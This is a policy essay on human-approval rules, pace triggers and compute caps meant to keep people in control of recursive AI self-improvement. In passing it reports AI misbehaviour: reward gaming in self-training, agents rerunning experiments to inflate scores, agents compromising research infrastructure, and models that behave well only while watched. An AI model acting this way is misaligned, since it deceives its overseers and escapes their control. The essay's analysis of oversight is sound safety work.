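> A named employee must approve every training run of more than 200 GPU-hours before it starts, and every successor model before it does any work outside its tests. Each approval covers one run or one model, and a training approval states how much computing the run may use. A run ends when anyone changes its code, its rewards, its rules for choosing data or its permitted settings. Runs that contribute to the same successor count together towards the 200 GPU-hours.

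The pledge also has to define approval. An approval should be a choice about a particular run or model, made by someone who has seen the proposal or the results and could have said no. An employee who writes a rule such as "any model that scores above 80 may go live" hasn't approved models that don't exist yet. An employee who lets a request pass because the system treats an hour's silence as consent hasn't approved it either.

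A-Evolve-Training ran four rounds without any approval. Under this rule, it would almost certainly have needed a new approval for each round, because it kept changing its own recipe.

### Five hard cases

Some training methods already automate parts of the cycle, so a drafter needs to know whether the rule covers them. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had one model write its own programming problems and learn from solving them. A program ran the code to check that each problem was valid and each answer correct. The model's reward for writing a problem was 1 − s, where s was the share of its own attempts that succeeded, or zero if they all failed, which favoured hard but solvable problems. With no human-written problems, the model scored 1.8 percentage points higher on average across programming and mathematics than the best comparable model trained on human-selected ones.

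The rule permits this method. Nobody can read every problem, but an employee can approve the method for generating them, the checking program and the computing budget, and then decide what happens to the trained model. Someone should still sample what the model writes during the run. One version produced a passage about outsmarting "less intelligent humans", which a score for correct code would not have flagged.

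A model that grades the answers used to train its successor is riskier, because training passes its grading errors on to the successor. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tested a simple form of this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). Their model answered each mathematics question many times, and the training program treated its most common answer as correct. At first the model improved about as much as one trained on the real answers. With longer training, it learnt to give the same answer to every question, which the program marked correct because all the attempts agreed. The rule allows a model to supply the training grades, but the employee who approves the successor needs results from a test that those grades didn't influence. The loop is closed if a high enough grade triggers the successor's installation without an employee's approval.

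A model can also write the training data for its own weight updates. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write study notes about it and train on the notes. A second stage of training rewarded the model for notes that improved its answers. When the model could no longer see the passages, it answered 47.0% of questions about them correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. Training on notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%.

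In that experiment, the model proposed an update, trained on it, took a test and went on to write better updates, with no person involved. If every change to the weights created a successor, the rule would forbid both the experiment and ordinary training, which changes the weights many thousands of times. The rule therefore treats a run with a fixed recipe as one unit. The model may keep updating itself during the run, but it can't do other work until someone approves the model. Without the computing limit, a company could approve one run and leave it going for a year.

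Continual learning after release is harder to fit into the rule, because the model keeps changing while people use it. The main technical obstacle to continual learning is that models tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani et al., 2026) addresses this by using a model that has seen an expert's demonstration as the teacher for a copy of itself that hasn't. The copy learnt new skills more accurately than with conventional fine-tuning and forgot much less.

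If such a model updated itself every night, no employee could approve each version before use. A company could freeze the models it uses for AI development and replace them only with approved versions. It could let customers' models keep learning, but require a new approval each time the updates had used a set amount of computing. At 5 GPU-hours a night, a limit of 200 GPU-hours would allow 40 nights between approvals. Computing is an imperfect measure of change because a little training can alter a model's behaviour a great deal, as it did when Claude Sonnet 5 post-trained Opus 4.8. The company should also repeat its safety tests on a fixed schedule, even if the updates have used little computing.

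Large runs often fail because of routine faults such as a broken chip. An agent needs no new approval to restart a run from its last saved point with the same recipe. If it fixes the failure by changing the reward or skipping part of the data, it has started a new run. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic says Claude diagnoses a broken pipeline, repairs and tests it, and then asks an engineer whether to deploy the fix, which is a sensible division of labour for such repairs.

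An agent should never restart a run that a person or a safety monitor stopped. It also shouldn't use the restart rule to repeat a successful run in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The agents that Owen and Bye studied repeated runs for this reason. An approver who saw only the highest-scoring run would think the method had worked.

### How far developers have closed the loop

Transformer's *Going in blind* reported that in February 2026 OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". That phrase could describe either an agent that fixed bugs in its own training code or one that chose the training method. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger as saying that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" is already happening. In these statements, neither OpenAI nor Hubinger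 says who decided to start a training run or use its result.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" by that month. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says this system will work "under human supervision", but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the 2028 target as a "fully autonomous" researcher. A fully autonomous researcher might not comply with the approval rule, though a supervised one could, so OpenAI would need to settle which it means before signing such a pledge.

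OpenAI says people still set research priorities and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". That would mean people control at least the start of large runs and the release of models. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of the text its agents produce. That small share is weak evidence about who decides, because an agent can order a training run in one line and then write ten thousand lines of code.

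AI has a growing role in choosing what to try. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI staff sampled ideas from GPT-6 Astra's development and credited them to people, but said that Codex helped generate key insights for pre-training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it could be too high or too low, but a systematic error would have to change a great deal in six months to produce a rise that large.

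The clearest example of a nearly closed cycle is OpenAI's use of GPT-5.6 Sol to post-train the smaller Luna from a vague prompt. This could still comply with the approval rule if an employee approved the run and later approved Luna's release. OpenAI's general statement that people make deployment decisions suggests that someone approved the release, but it doesn't document either approval.

Outsiders have little to check these accounts against. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, described an October report on the companies' work towards self-improving AI as "a rare look". Between August and October, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not get unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The public evidence is consistent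 with people still approving frontier models before use, but it doesn't show how long they take or how often they refuse.

A company may never make a single decision to let AI recursively improve itself, though Axios reported in April that an Anthropic co-founder expects one between 2027 and 2030 and calls that step "the ultimate risk". The company could instead let AI propose training runs this year, launch them the next, and decide whether to adopt the results internally the year after, each time for a good practical reason. If a pledge lists in advance the decisions that need human approval, each of these handovers would be a visible breach.

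### A signature without understanding

The main objection to the approval rule is that a company could keep it perfectly while people lost control of what they were approving. The argument has four premises:

1. A company keeps the rule whenever an authorised person approves a run or a model.
2. A person can approve something without understanding it.
3. As AI systems do more of the research, approvers will understand less of it.
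4. An approver who doesn't understand a model can't control what it does.

The first is true of the rule as written, and the second is familiar from software licences. The third is a prediction, but current trends support it. By October, OpenAI's agents were doing about 46 hours of work per researcher per day (5.7 eight-hour workdays), all of which the researcher had to keep up with. Running time doesn't measure quality, and much of that work may be easy to check. But OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, and Hubinger says that auditing models for alignment is getting really hard (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Behind the Curtain*).

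The fourth premise is too strong. A building inspector can close an unsafe stairwell without being able to design a tower. An approver needs to recognise bad evidence and be able to stop the work, which takes less knowledge than building the model. Still, the approver does need to catch some faults. Suppose that a fraction q of successor models have a serious fault, and that approvers catch a fraction d of those. If faults arise independently, the chance that at least one faulty model gets through in n generations is

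1 − (1 − q(1 − d))ⁿ.

With a fault in 5% of models, the chance of approving at least one faulty model over 20 generations is 64% if approvers catch no faults, 40% if they catch half and 10% if they catch nine in ten. These figures are invented, and in practice a faulty model could pass its fault on or help to hide it, but they show how much the risk depends on how well approvers check models before signing off.

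One reply to the objection is that a pledge could guarantee time for review by requiring 14 days between the final test results and putting a model to work. This would also limit any single line of successors to 26 generations a year. Time does expose mistakes. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, and it made more corrections later in the month. But mathematicians know how to check a proof. An extra two weeks helps much less if nobody knows how to test for a fault, such as behaving well only while people are watching.

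Independent evidence addresses part of that problem. The agents that built a model shouldn't write the only tests of it, and someone outside the project should examine the results. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of the risks from automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, METR thought the staff survey cited in the report was too small and poorly framed to reveal much about overall risk. Anthropic's own process had let these weaknesses through. However, METR published its review in May, and an approver would need such criticism before the model went to work. Tests may also fail to keep up with the models, as Chris Painter of METR has warned.

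The approver must also have the power to refuse. OpenAI showed in July 2026 that a leading developer can stop important work. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service it used for training and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. But stopping work after an incident is easier to justify to colleagues than refusing a model because the evidence seems weak. The approver should therefore not report to the manager responsible for the launch, and nobody should be able to overrule a refusal without informing the board in writing.

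Later events at OpenAI suggest a gap in this reply. In August, the company further restricted its Astra models. In the following week, their computing fell by 59% in the training workloads OpenAI analysed, but other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost. Moving chips to less dangerous work is reasonable, but if an approver rejects a training method, a team could try it on another model the same afternoon. A refusal should therefore cover the method as well as the run, until someone approves the method afresh.

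A record of refusals can help show whether approvers use their power to refuse. If one proposal in ten deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would have about a 0.5% chance of approving 50 in a row. Nobody knows the true proportion, so an unbroken run of approvals is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove negligence. A company could also produce refusals by submitting a few hopeless proposals, so the record should include the reasons for each refusal and what the team changed before trying again.

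Together, these measures address much of the objection when a fault shows up in tests that people can interpret, because the approver has evidence to examine, time to examine it and the authority to act. They don't help much with a fault that neither the tests nor the approver can detect, and such faults are likely to matter more as the models improve. OpenAI says it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI". A company in that position should require the approver to refuse when the evidence is inconclusive, since otherwise the rule would allow each new generation of models to go ahead when people understand it least.

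### The five tests

An auditor can check compliance with most of the rule from records. The system that assigns chips to jobs records when each run started and how much compute it used, and the auditor can compare the start times with the approval dates. It is harder to tell when internal use began, because an engineer can give a model a task without announcing it. The company should therefore set up its systems to block the use of any model that has no approval on file.

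The pledge also needs to exempt ordinary tools such as spam filters and recommendation systems. Many companies retrain these automatically and install the new version if it scores better, which is a small closed loop, but these models can't design anything. The pledge can leave them out by defining a successor as a model that can write software or direct other AI systems.

The rule directly covers the dangerous case, since a chain of models can't continue without a person's approval. It is weaker against improvements that don't change a model's weights. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, may become much more capable without any training run. A drafter should therefore require the same approval before a substantially rewritten scaffold is used for AI development.

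The rule is better timed than any check after release, because it applies before a large run and again before internal use. It leaves small runs unchecked until someone wants to use the resulting model. This gap is reasonable because it lets researchers experiment, as long as the small models stay in secure test environments.

A company could still get around the rule by calling a model's work "extended testing" and letting it write real training code for a month. To prevent this, the pledge should count any output that enters a product, a codebase or another training run as work. A company could also divide the approvals among so many junior employees that no one follows the whole sequence, so the same senior person should see every approval in a line of successors. If the pledge set no waiting period, even that person could approve one model a day, and each approval would comply with the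 rule however fast the models were improving.

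## Drawing the line at the pace of AI progress

A company could also promise to halt or slow development once AI had sped up AI progress by a stated factor, such as two, regardless of what its staff had approved. Until then, it could automate searches, code and research as it liked. Because the trigger depends on the outcome and not the method, a company can't escape it by renaming a search or splitting a training run. But someone has to measure the pace, choose a normal pace to compare it with, and work out how much of the difference AI caused.

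### What it takes to double the pace

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Suppose a developer triples its training compute every year, and better algorithms also triple what it gets from each unit of compute every year. Its effective compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 each year.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so effective compute would have to grow 81-fold a year (9 × 9) instead of 9-fold. If training compute still only triples, better algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

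Researchers improve algorithms by thinking of ideas and testing them, which takes labour and experiment compute, meaning the chips that run the tests. If both count equally, algorithms improve at

√(labour × experiment compute)

times the old rate, where each input is a multiple of what it would have been without AI. With experiment compute unchanged, tripling the rate takes a ninefold labour uplift. Training compute supplies half the usual progress in this example and doesn't speed up, so the overall pace is (1 + √U)/2, where U is the uplift.

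| Labour uplift | Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 times | 9 times | 1 |
| 2 times | 4.7 times | 14 times | 1.2 |
| 4 times | 9 times | 27 times | 1.5 |
| 9 times | 27 times | 81 times | 2 |
| 25 times | 243 times | 729 times | 3 |

AI that makes researchers twice as productive therefore speeds up overall progress by only about a fifth. If a fivefold criterion like the one in OpenAI's framework referred to the overall pace, meeting it would require an 81-fold increase in researcher productivity.

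A pledge has to specify whether the speed of research or the overall pace of progress must double. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. He finds that an uplift of about 3.5 would double the speed of research and development, not counting the training compute that goes into the final model. With the same weights, doubling the overall pace in the example above would take an uplift of 7.4. A company that promised to stop when its research doubled in speed would therefore stop at less than half the uplift of one that waited for overall progress to double.

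The answer also depends on how much algorithms normally contribute. If they improved sixfold a year while compute tripled, doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 7 instead of 9. This case may be closer to the truth for Anthropic, whose chief science officer writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities (Kaplan, 2026).

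The square-root formula assumes that extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of chips. If every idea needed a long test and the chips were already busy, faster researchers would only lengthen the queue of tests, and no amount of uplift would double the pace. Economists disagree about which assumption is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025) tried to measure how well labour and chips replace each other, using data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

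Diminishing returns raise the uplift a company needs over time, because later improvements take more work once researchers have used up the easy ones. New staff and new chips made up for this at the old pace, but at the doubled pace the easy improvements run out faster and hiring doesn't speed up. Suppose that each threefold gain makes the next one 20% harder, and that ordinary growth covers one such step a year. After a year at the doubled pace, researchers have taken three steps, and two remain uncovered. To keep the pace doubled, they need 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times the research effort. If all of the increase has to come from labour, the uplift must rise by a factor of 1.44², from 9 to about 19. The 20% is invented, but the example shows why a ninefold uplift that doubles the pace this year may not do so next year.

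### What METR found at Anthropic

METR tried to measure a real speed-up during its 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR interviewed staff and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, and figures on computing, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

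The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index uses item response theory, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale, so a model's score can be estimated from only some of the benchmarks. Anthropic's version, called AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. *Epoch AI*, a short guide to the organisation and its index, says that AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

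Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised this estimate from about 1.7.

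The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

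METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that the staff had no agreed view.

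If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. On METR's central estimate, then, a pledge that applied once AI had doubled the pace would not apply yet. With the same 80% share, METR's low and high figures give 1.24 and 2.6 times. In the simple model above, those paces would require labour uplifts of about 2 and 18.

Readers can't check most of this. METR could publish its broadest conclusions and point out where a redaction mattered, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. It also redacted the analysis behind METR's finding that there was no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Some of the redacted evidence was ambiguous even to those who saw it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

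The assessment is good evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up, but much weaker evidence about whether the company has passed any particular threshold between 1.3 and 3, where most drafters would want to set one. A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

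### How much faster researchers must be working

Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubled pace implies a much larger change inside the company. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Following the same steps as above, Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Squaring those figures gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9. Because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas, Cotra guesses that the uplift must now be about 10, though it could be substantially more or less.

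An uplift of 10 means that each researcher thinks, reads, types and does everything else ten times as fast. This is different from having ten times as many researchers, who would have to divide the work and coordinate.

Cotra notes that Anthropic staff gave a similar figure in informal emoji-reaction polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Kwa had estimated an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents in the second quarter of 2026, which would give an overall pace of only 1.3 in the simple model. Uplift could have risen sharply by October, when Anthropic had stronger models, and Kwa didn't count help with work other than coding. Still, an index and a poll are weak evidence for a fourfold rise in a few months.

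Extra computing power for experiments could explain part of the gap. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI made researchers faster, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to buy more chips for their experiments. In the simple model, a threefold labour uplift would be enough to double the pace if experiment compute had tripled beyond its usual growth. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra chips are counted.

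This is a serious objection to Cotra's figure, because METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out extra chips for experiments. However, Tadepalli infers from an incentive, not from Anthropic's accounts, that the company bought extra chips. If it did buy them because AI had given researchers more ideas to test, then AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. A pledge that applies to acceleration "because of AI" needs to specify whether such purchases count.

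### When acceleration sustains itself

The pace of AI progress can double once without continuing to rise. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham ask when acceleration becomes self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if the company adds no staff or chips.

The model behind the note appears in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, usually making it harder to keep up the same percentage growth. They also produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. Cunningham and colleagues measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself when

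direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research) > 1.

The growth rate rises only if a 1% improvement in algorithms increases the amount of improvement per year by more than 1%, so the total must exceed 1. Suppose the direct effect is 0.6, a 1% gain in algorithms raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability raises research output by 0.6%. The total is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so growth slows unless the company adds staff or chips. If AI became more useful and a 1% gain in capability raised research output by 1%, the total would be 1.1 and growth would speed up by itself.

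In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Cunningham and colleagues use rough data to estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the real figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it has been rising. Over ten points, a gain of 9% per point compounds to 2.4 times the productivity, and a gain of 15% to 4 times. By this estimate, AI development had not reached the 15% threshold in September 2026.

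METR's later assessment doesn't settle whether the condition has been met, because a company whose staff and computing are also growing can double its pace without meeting it. The acceleration could also fade if data, training compute or experiments run short, or if AI becomes very good at research tasks with clear scores without improving at the rest. Whitfill and Cunningham don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

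A pace trigger could miss the start of such an acceleration. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares the feedback to an epidemic and defines a reproduction number,

R = χa/σ.

Here *a* is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. Each gain leads to a larger one in the next cycle when R is above 1, and to a smaller one when R is below 1.

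Suppose a gain could make research 10% more productive, but 60% of the benefit survives and progress becomes 8% harder. R is then 0.6 × 10/8 = 0.75. If the company sped up its reviews so that 90% of the benefit survived, R would rise to 1.125, even though no model had become more capable. If each improvement takes six months to make research faster, Burtsev's equations imply that an initial gain would take nearly three years to double, even in the fastest case, so an assessor watching a benchmark would see almost no change at first.

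A fast pace doesn't prove that R is above 1 either, because large spending on people and chips can produce rapid progress without strong feedback. In Burtsev's model, several developers that learn from one another can also be self-amplifying as a group even if none of them would be alone. A company could then keep a pledge that covers only its own feedback while contributing to a loop that runs through its competitors.

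### Capping training compute instead

Training compute is much easier to measure than pace, so a drafter might cap compute instead. The company could promise, for example, never to use more than 10²⁶ operations on one training run. An auditor could check a planned run against the limit before it started, using the number of chips and how long the company planned to run them.

Such a cap would have permitted most of Anthropic's recent progress. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations each, often far less.

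The example at the start of this section shows how a lower cap could fail too. Suppose the company froze training compute, but AI had tripled the rate at which its algorithms improved. Effective compute would still grow 27 times a year, which is 1.5 times the pace before AI sped anything up. Freezing training compute would probably slow algorithmic progress as well, since Cunningham and colleagues note that the two have historically gone together. But the cap would not restrict the feedback itself.

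OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a better proposal in November. Developers would agree on limits based on pre-training loss and other measures, and would cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls when a company improves its algorithms or data as well as when it adds compute.

Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's own loss figures. He wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and welcomed shared measures for that purpose, but found three problems with using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. Companies can also alter the loss figure by changing how they train or test. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports his third objection, that a limit on loss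 would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 12 points lower, 137 to 149. Loss doesn't capture these differences, and raw compute is likely to capture even less, because it also leaves out algorithmic gains in pre-training.

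Tadepalli's argument supports a cap on all research compute, including experiments. This would restrict the feedback more directly, because even very fast researchers would have to choose which ideas to test. But the company would need to count many small jobs instead of a few large runs, and it could still make each experiment more efficient. A cap on training compute is a reasonable backstop, but a company could comply with it for years while AI took over its research.

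### Writing a pace trigger

A pace trigger comes late because the company has to make fast progress before anyone can measure it. Suppose the pace doubles on 1 January and an assessor compares each twelve-month period with the old rate. On 1 July, the measured pace will be only 1.5 times the old rate. It won't reach 2 until the end of December, when effective compute will have grown 81-fold in a year, instead of 9-fold at the old pace. A six-month window would show the doubling by July, after 9-fold growth instead of 3-fold, but it would be less reliable because it would include fewer models. By the time the trigger fires, the models responsible for the acceleration may already be building their successors.

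The assessor must include internal models, because leaving them out would add a further delay. In December, Anthropic disclosed data on three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and the November model scored well above the company's best public model. It is better to date a model from the day most employees can use it than from its release, because it can start speeding up research on that day.

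The choice of baseline can determine whether a pledge applies. A pledge with a threshold of 1.5 would apply to Anthropic if the assessor used the company's own history, which gives 1.9, but not if the baseline were models from all developers, which gives 1.4. If the baseline is a company's own history, a company that progressed slowly before signing would also reach the threshold sooner than one that had always been fast. Comparing each year with the year before is worse. With a threshold of 2, a company could speed up 1.9 times every year and never reach it, though after three years it would be moving nearly seven times as fast as when it signed. The pledge should therefore name fixed dates for the baseline.

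Attributing the acceleration to AI is harder than measuring it. If AI caused 80% of the increase to a 1.9-fold pace, as METR guessed, AI alone raised the pace to 1.72 times the baseline. If it caused 45%, which would fit Tadepalli's argument, AI alone raised it to 1.41 times. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates its computing power. Those figures would help, but AI could perform most of the research without making it much faster.

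A pledge that ignores what causes faster progress also has a drawback. Kwa points out that tripling compute each year multiplies research input by about 1.6 even without help from AI, so a company could trigger the pledge just by buying chips faster. But a pledge that counted only AI's contribution could allow research to speed up a great deal. In one of Kwa's examples, compute grows eightfold over two years while labour uplift reaches 3.5. Research then runs about five times as fast, although AI's labour has only doubled its speed.

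A clause can avoid some of this dispute by allowing the company to subtract one cause that records can document:

> Every quarter, an independent assessor will estimate how fast the company's best models, including internal ones, have improved over the past six months on an index that the assessor controls. If the central estimate exceeds 1.5 times the company's rate from March 2024 to October 2025, the company will not start any new training run for a successor model until the assessor approves stricter limits. The company may subtract only the effect of faster growth in training compute.

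The company can't subtract the effect of extra chips for experiments from its pace of progress, because AI may be the reason it bought them. It can't subtract the effect of hiring either, which is harsher because a company that doubled its research staff might have to stop even if AI had contributed little.

The clause uses a central estimate because the measurements are too imprecise for a stricter rule. If an assessor's errors were proportionally as large as METR's, a company whose pace hadn't changed would get an interval from about 0.8 to 1.5. Requiring proof that the pace was below 1.5 could therefore halt a company that hadn't sped up. Measurement may also get worse, since Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

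The assessor needs to control the index because most of AECI's benchmarks are Anthropic's own. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of an earlier jump in Anthropic's scores, raised the possibility that the company had optimised its models more for its internal tests, which would inflate the scores. Under a pledge, a company would instead be tempted to understate its progress, and it could do so by dropping the benchmarks on which it was improving fastest.

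Ordinary tools wouldn't trigger the pledge. The spam filter team, for example, could automate anything, since its work wouldn't affect the index. But if METR's main estimate of 1.9 is right, Anthropic would have to stop on the day it signed. A company in that position would probably ask for a higher threshold, such as 3, which would delay the warning even further.

The clause also does not cover a closed loop that runs slowly. As long as the models improved at the old rate, the assessor's figure would stay at 1. A company that relied on this clause alone could hand over all its research to its models and not realize it until progress began to speed up.

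## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic already has a published trigger that depends partly on the pace of AI progress. This AI research threshold is the level in its frontier safety framework that concerns AI automating or speeding up AI research. The current wording is in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and which Cotra still treated as the latest version in November. A drafter could copy the threshold and add a promise to stop, but Anthropic makes no such promise, and it rewrote the threshold three times between February and July.

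### From entry-level researchers to the pace of progress

The first version of the policy, in 2023, had no threshold for AI research. Anthropic added one the next year.

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: AI that can fully automate entry-level AI research, and AI that dramatically speeds up the growth of effective compute |
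| 3.0, February 2026 | Among other things, AI that packs two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same doubling, but explicitly of progress in AI capabilities |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff, or a doubled pace of progress that seems likely to rise further |

The lower of the two 2025 levels, AI R&D-4, compared a model with a junior researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this level, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced both levels with a single threshold about large, top-tier research teams, so a model could now match a junior researcher without crossing a threshold. Anthropic concedes in the current policy that it may make sense to add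 thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

Readers soon noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" in version 3.0 could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. The difference is large because, in the simple model from the previous section, doubling productivity raises the overall pace by only about a fifth. In April Anthropic chose the first reading, which means it takes far more AI assistance to cross the threshold. Anthropic said on its website that this did not significantly change the policy's substance, while the policy's changelog describes "some substantive changes".

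The July revision addressed the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose the easy ideas run out, so that progress without AI would fall to half its old rate, and AI doubles it again. Models would then improve as fast as before, with half of that speed coming from AI. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue at the old rate. It wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and admits that this has been difficult to put into practice.

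### Replacing the staff or doubling the pace

Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if it determines that either of two things has happened.

One of Anthropic's criteria is that its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, the models would have to do all of their work for $5 billion or less. Models that could do only 95% of the work would not meet this criterion, however cheap they were.

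Available evidence suggests models were still short of this threshold in the summer. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR couldn't find the upper limit of the model's abilities, but thought it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model had made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

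The other possibility is "dramatic acceleration", which is what people have been arguing about. It has four conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve overall.
2. The new rate is double both the rate the company would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models.
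3. It is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering, and not to other causes such as hiring or extra chips.
4. If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The first condition includes the word "expects", so a company that forecasts a doubled pace for next year already meets it. This partly answers the objection that a pace trigger always comes late. However, the wording doesn't specify whether to count only Anthropic's models or every developer's, and METR's estimate was much lower when it included every developer's models.

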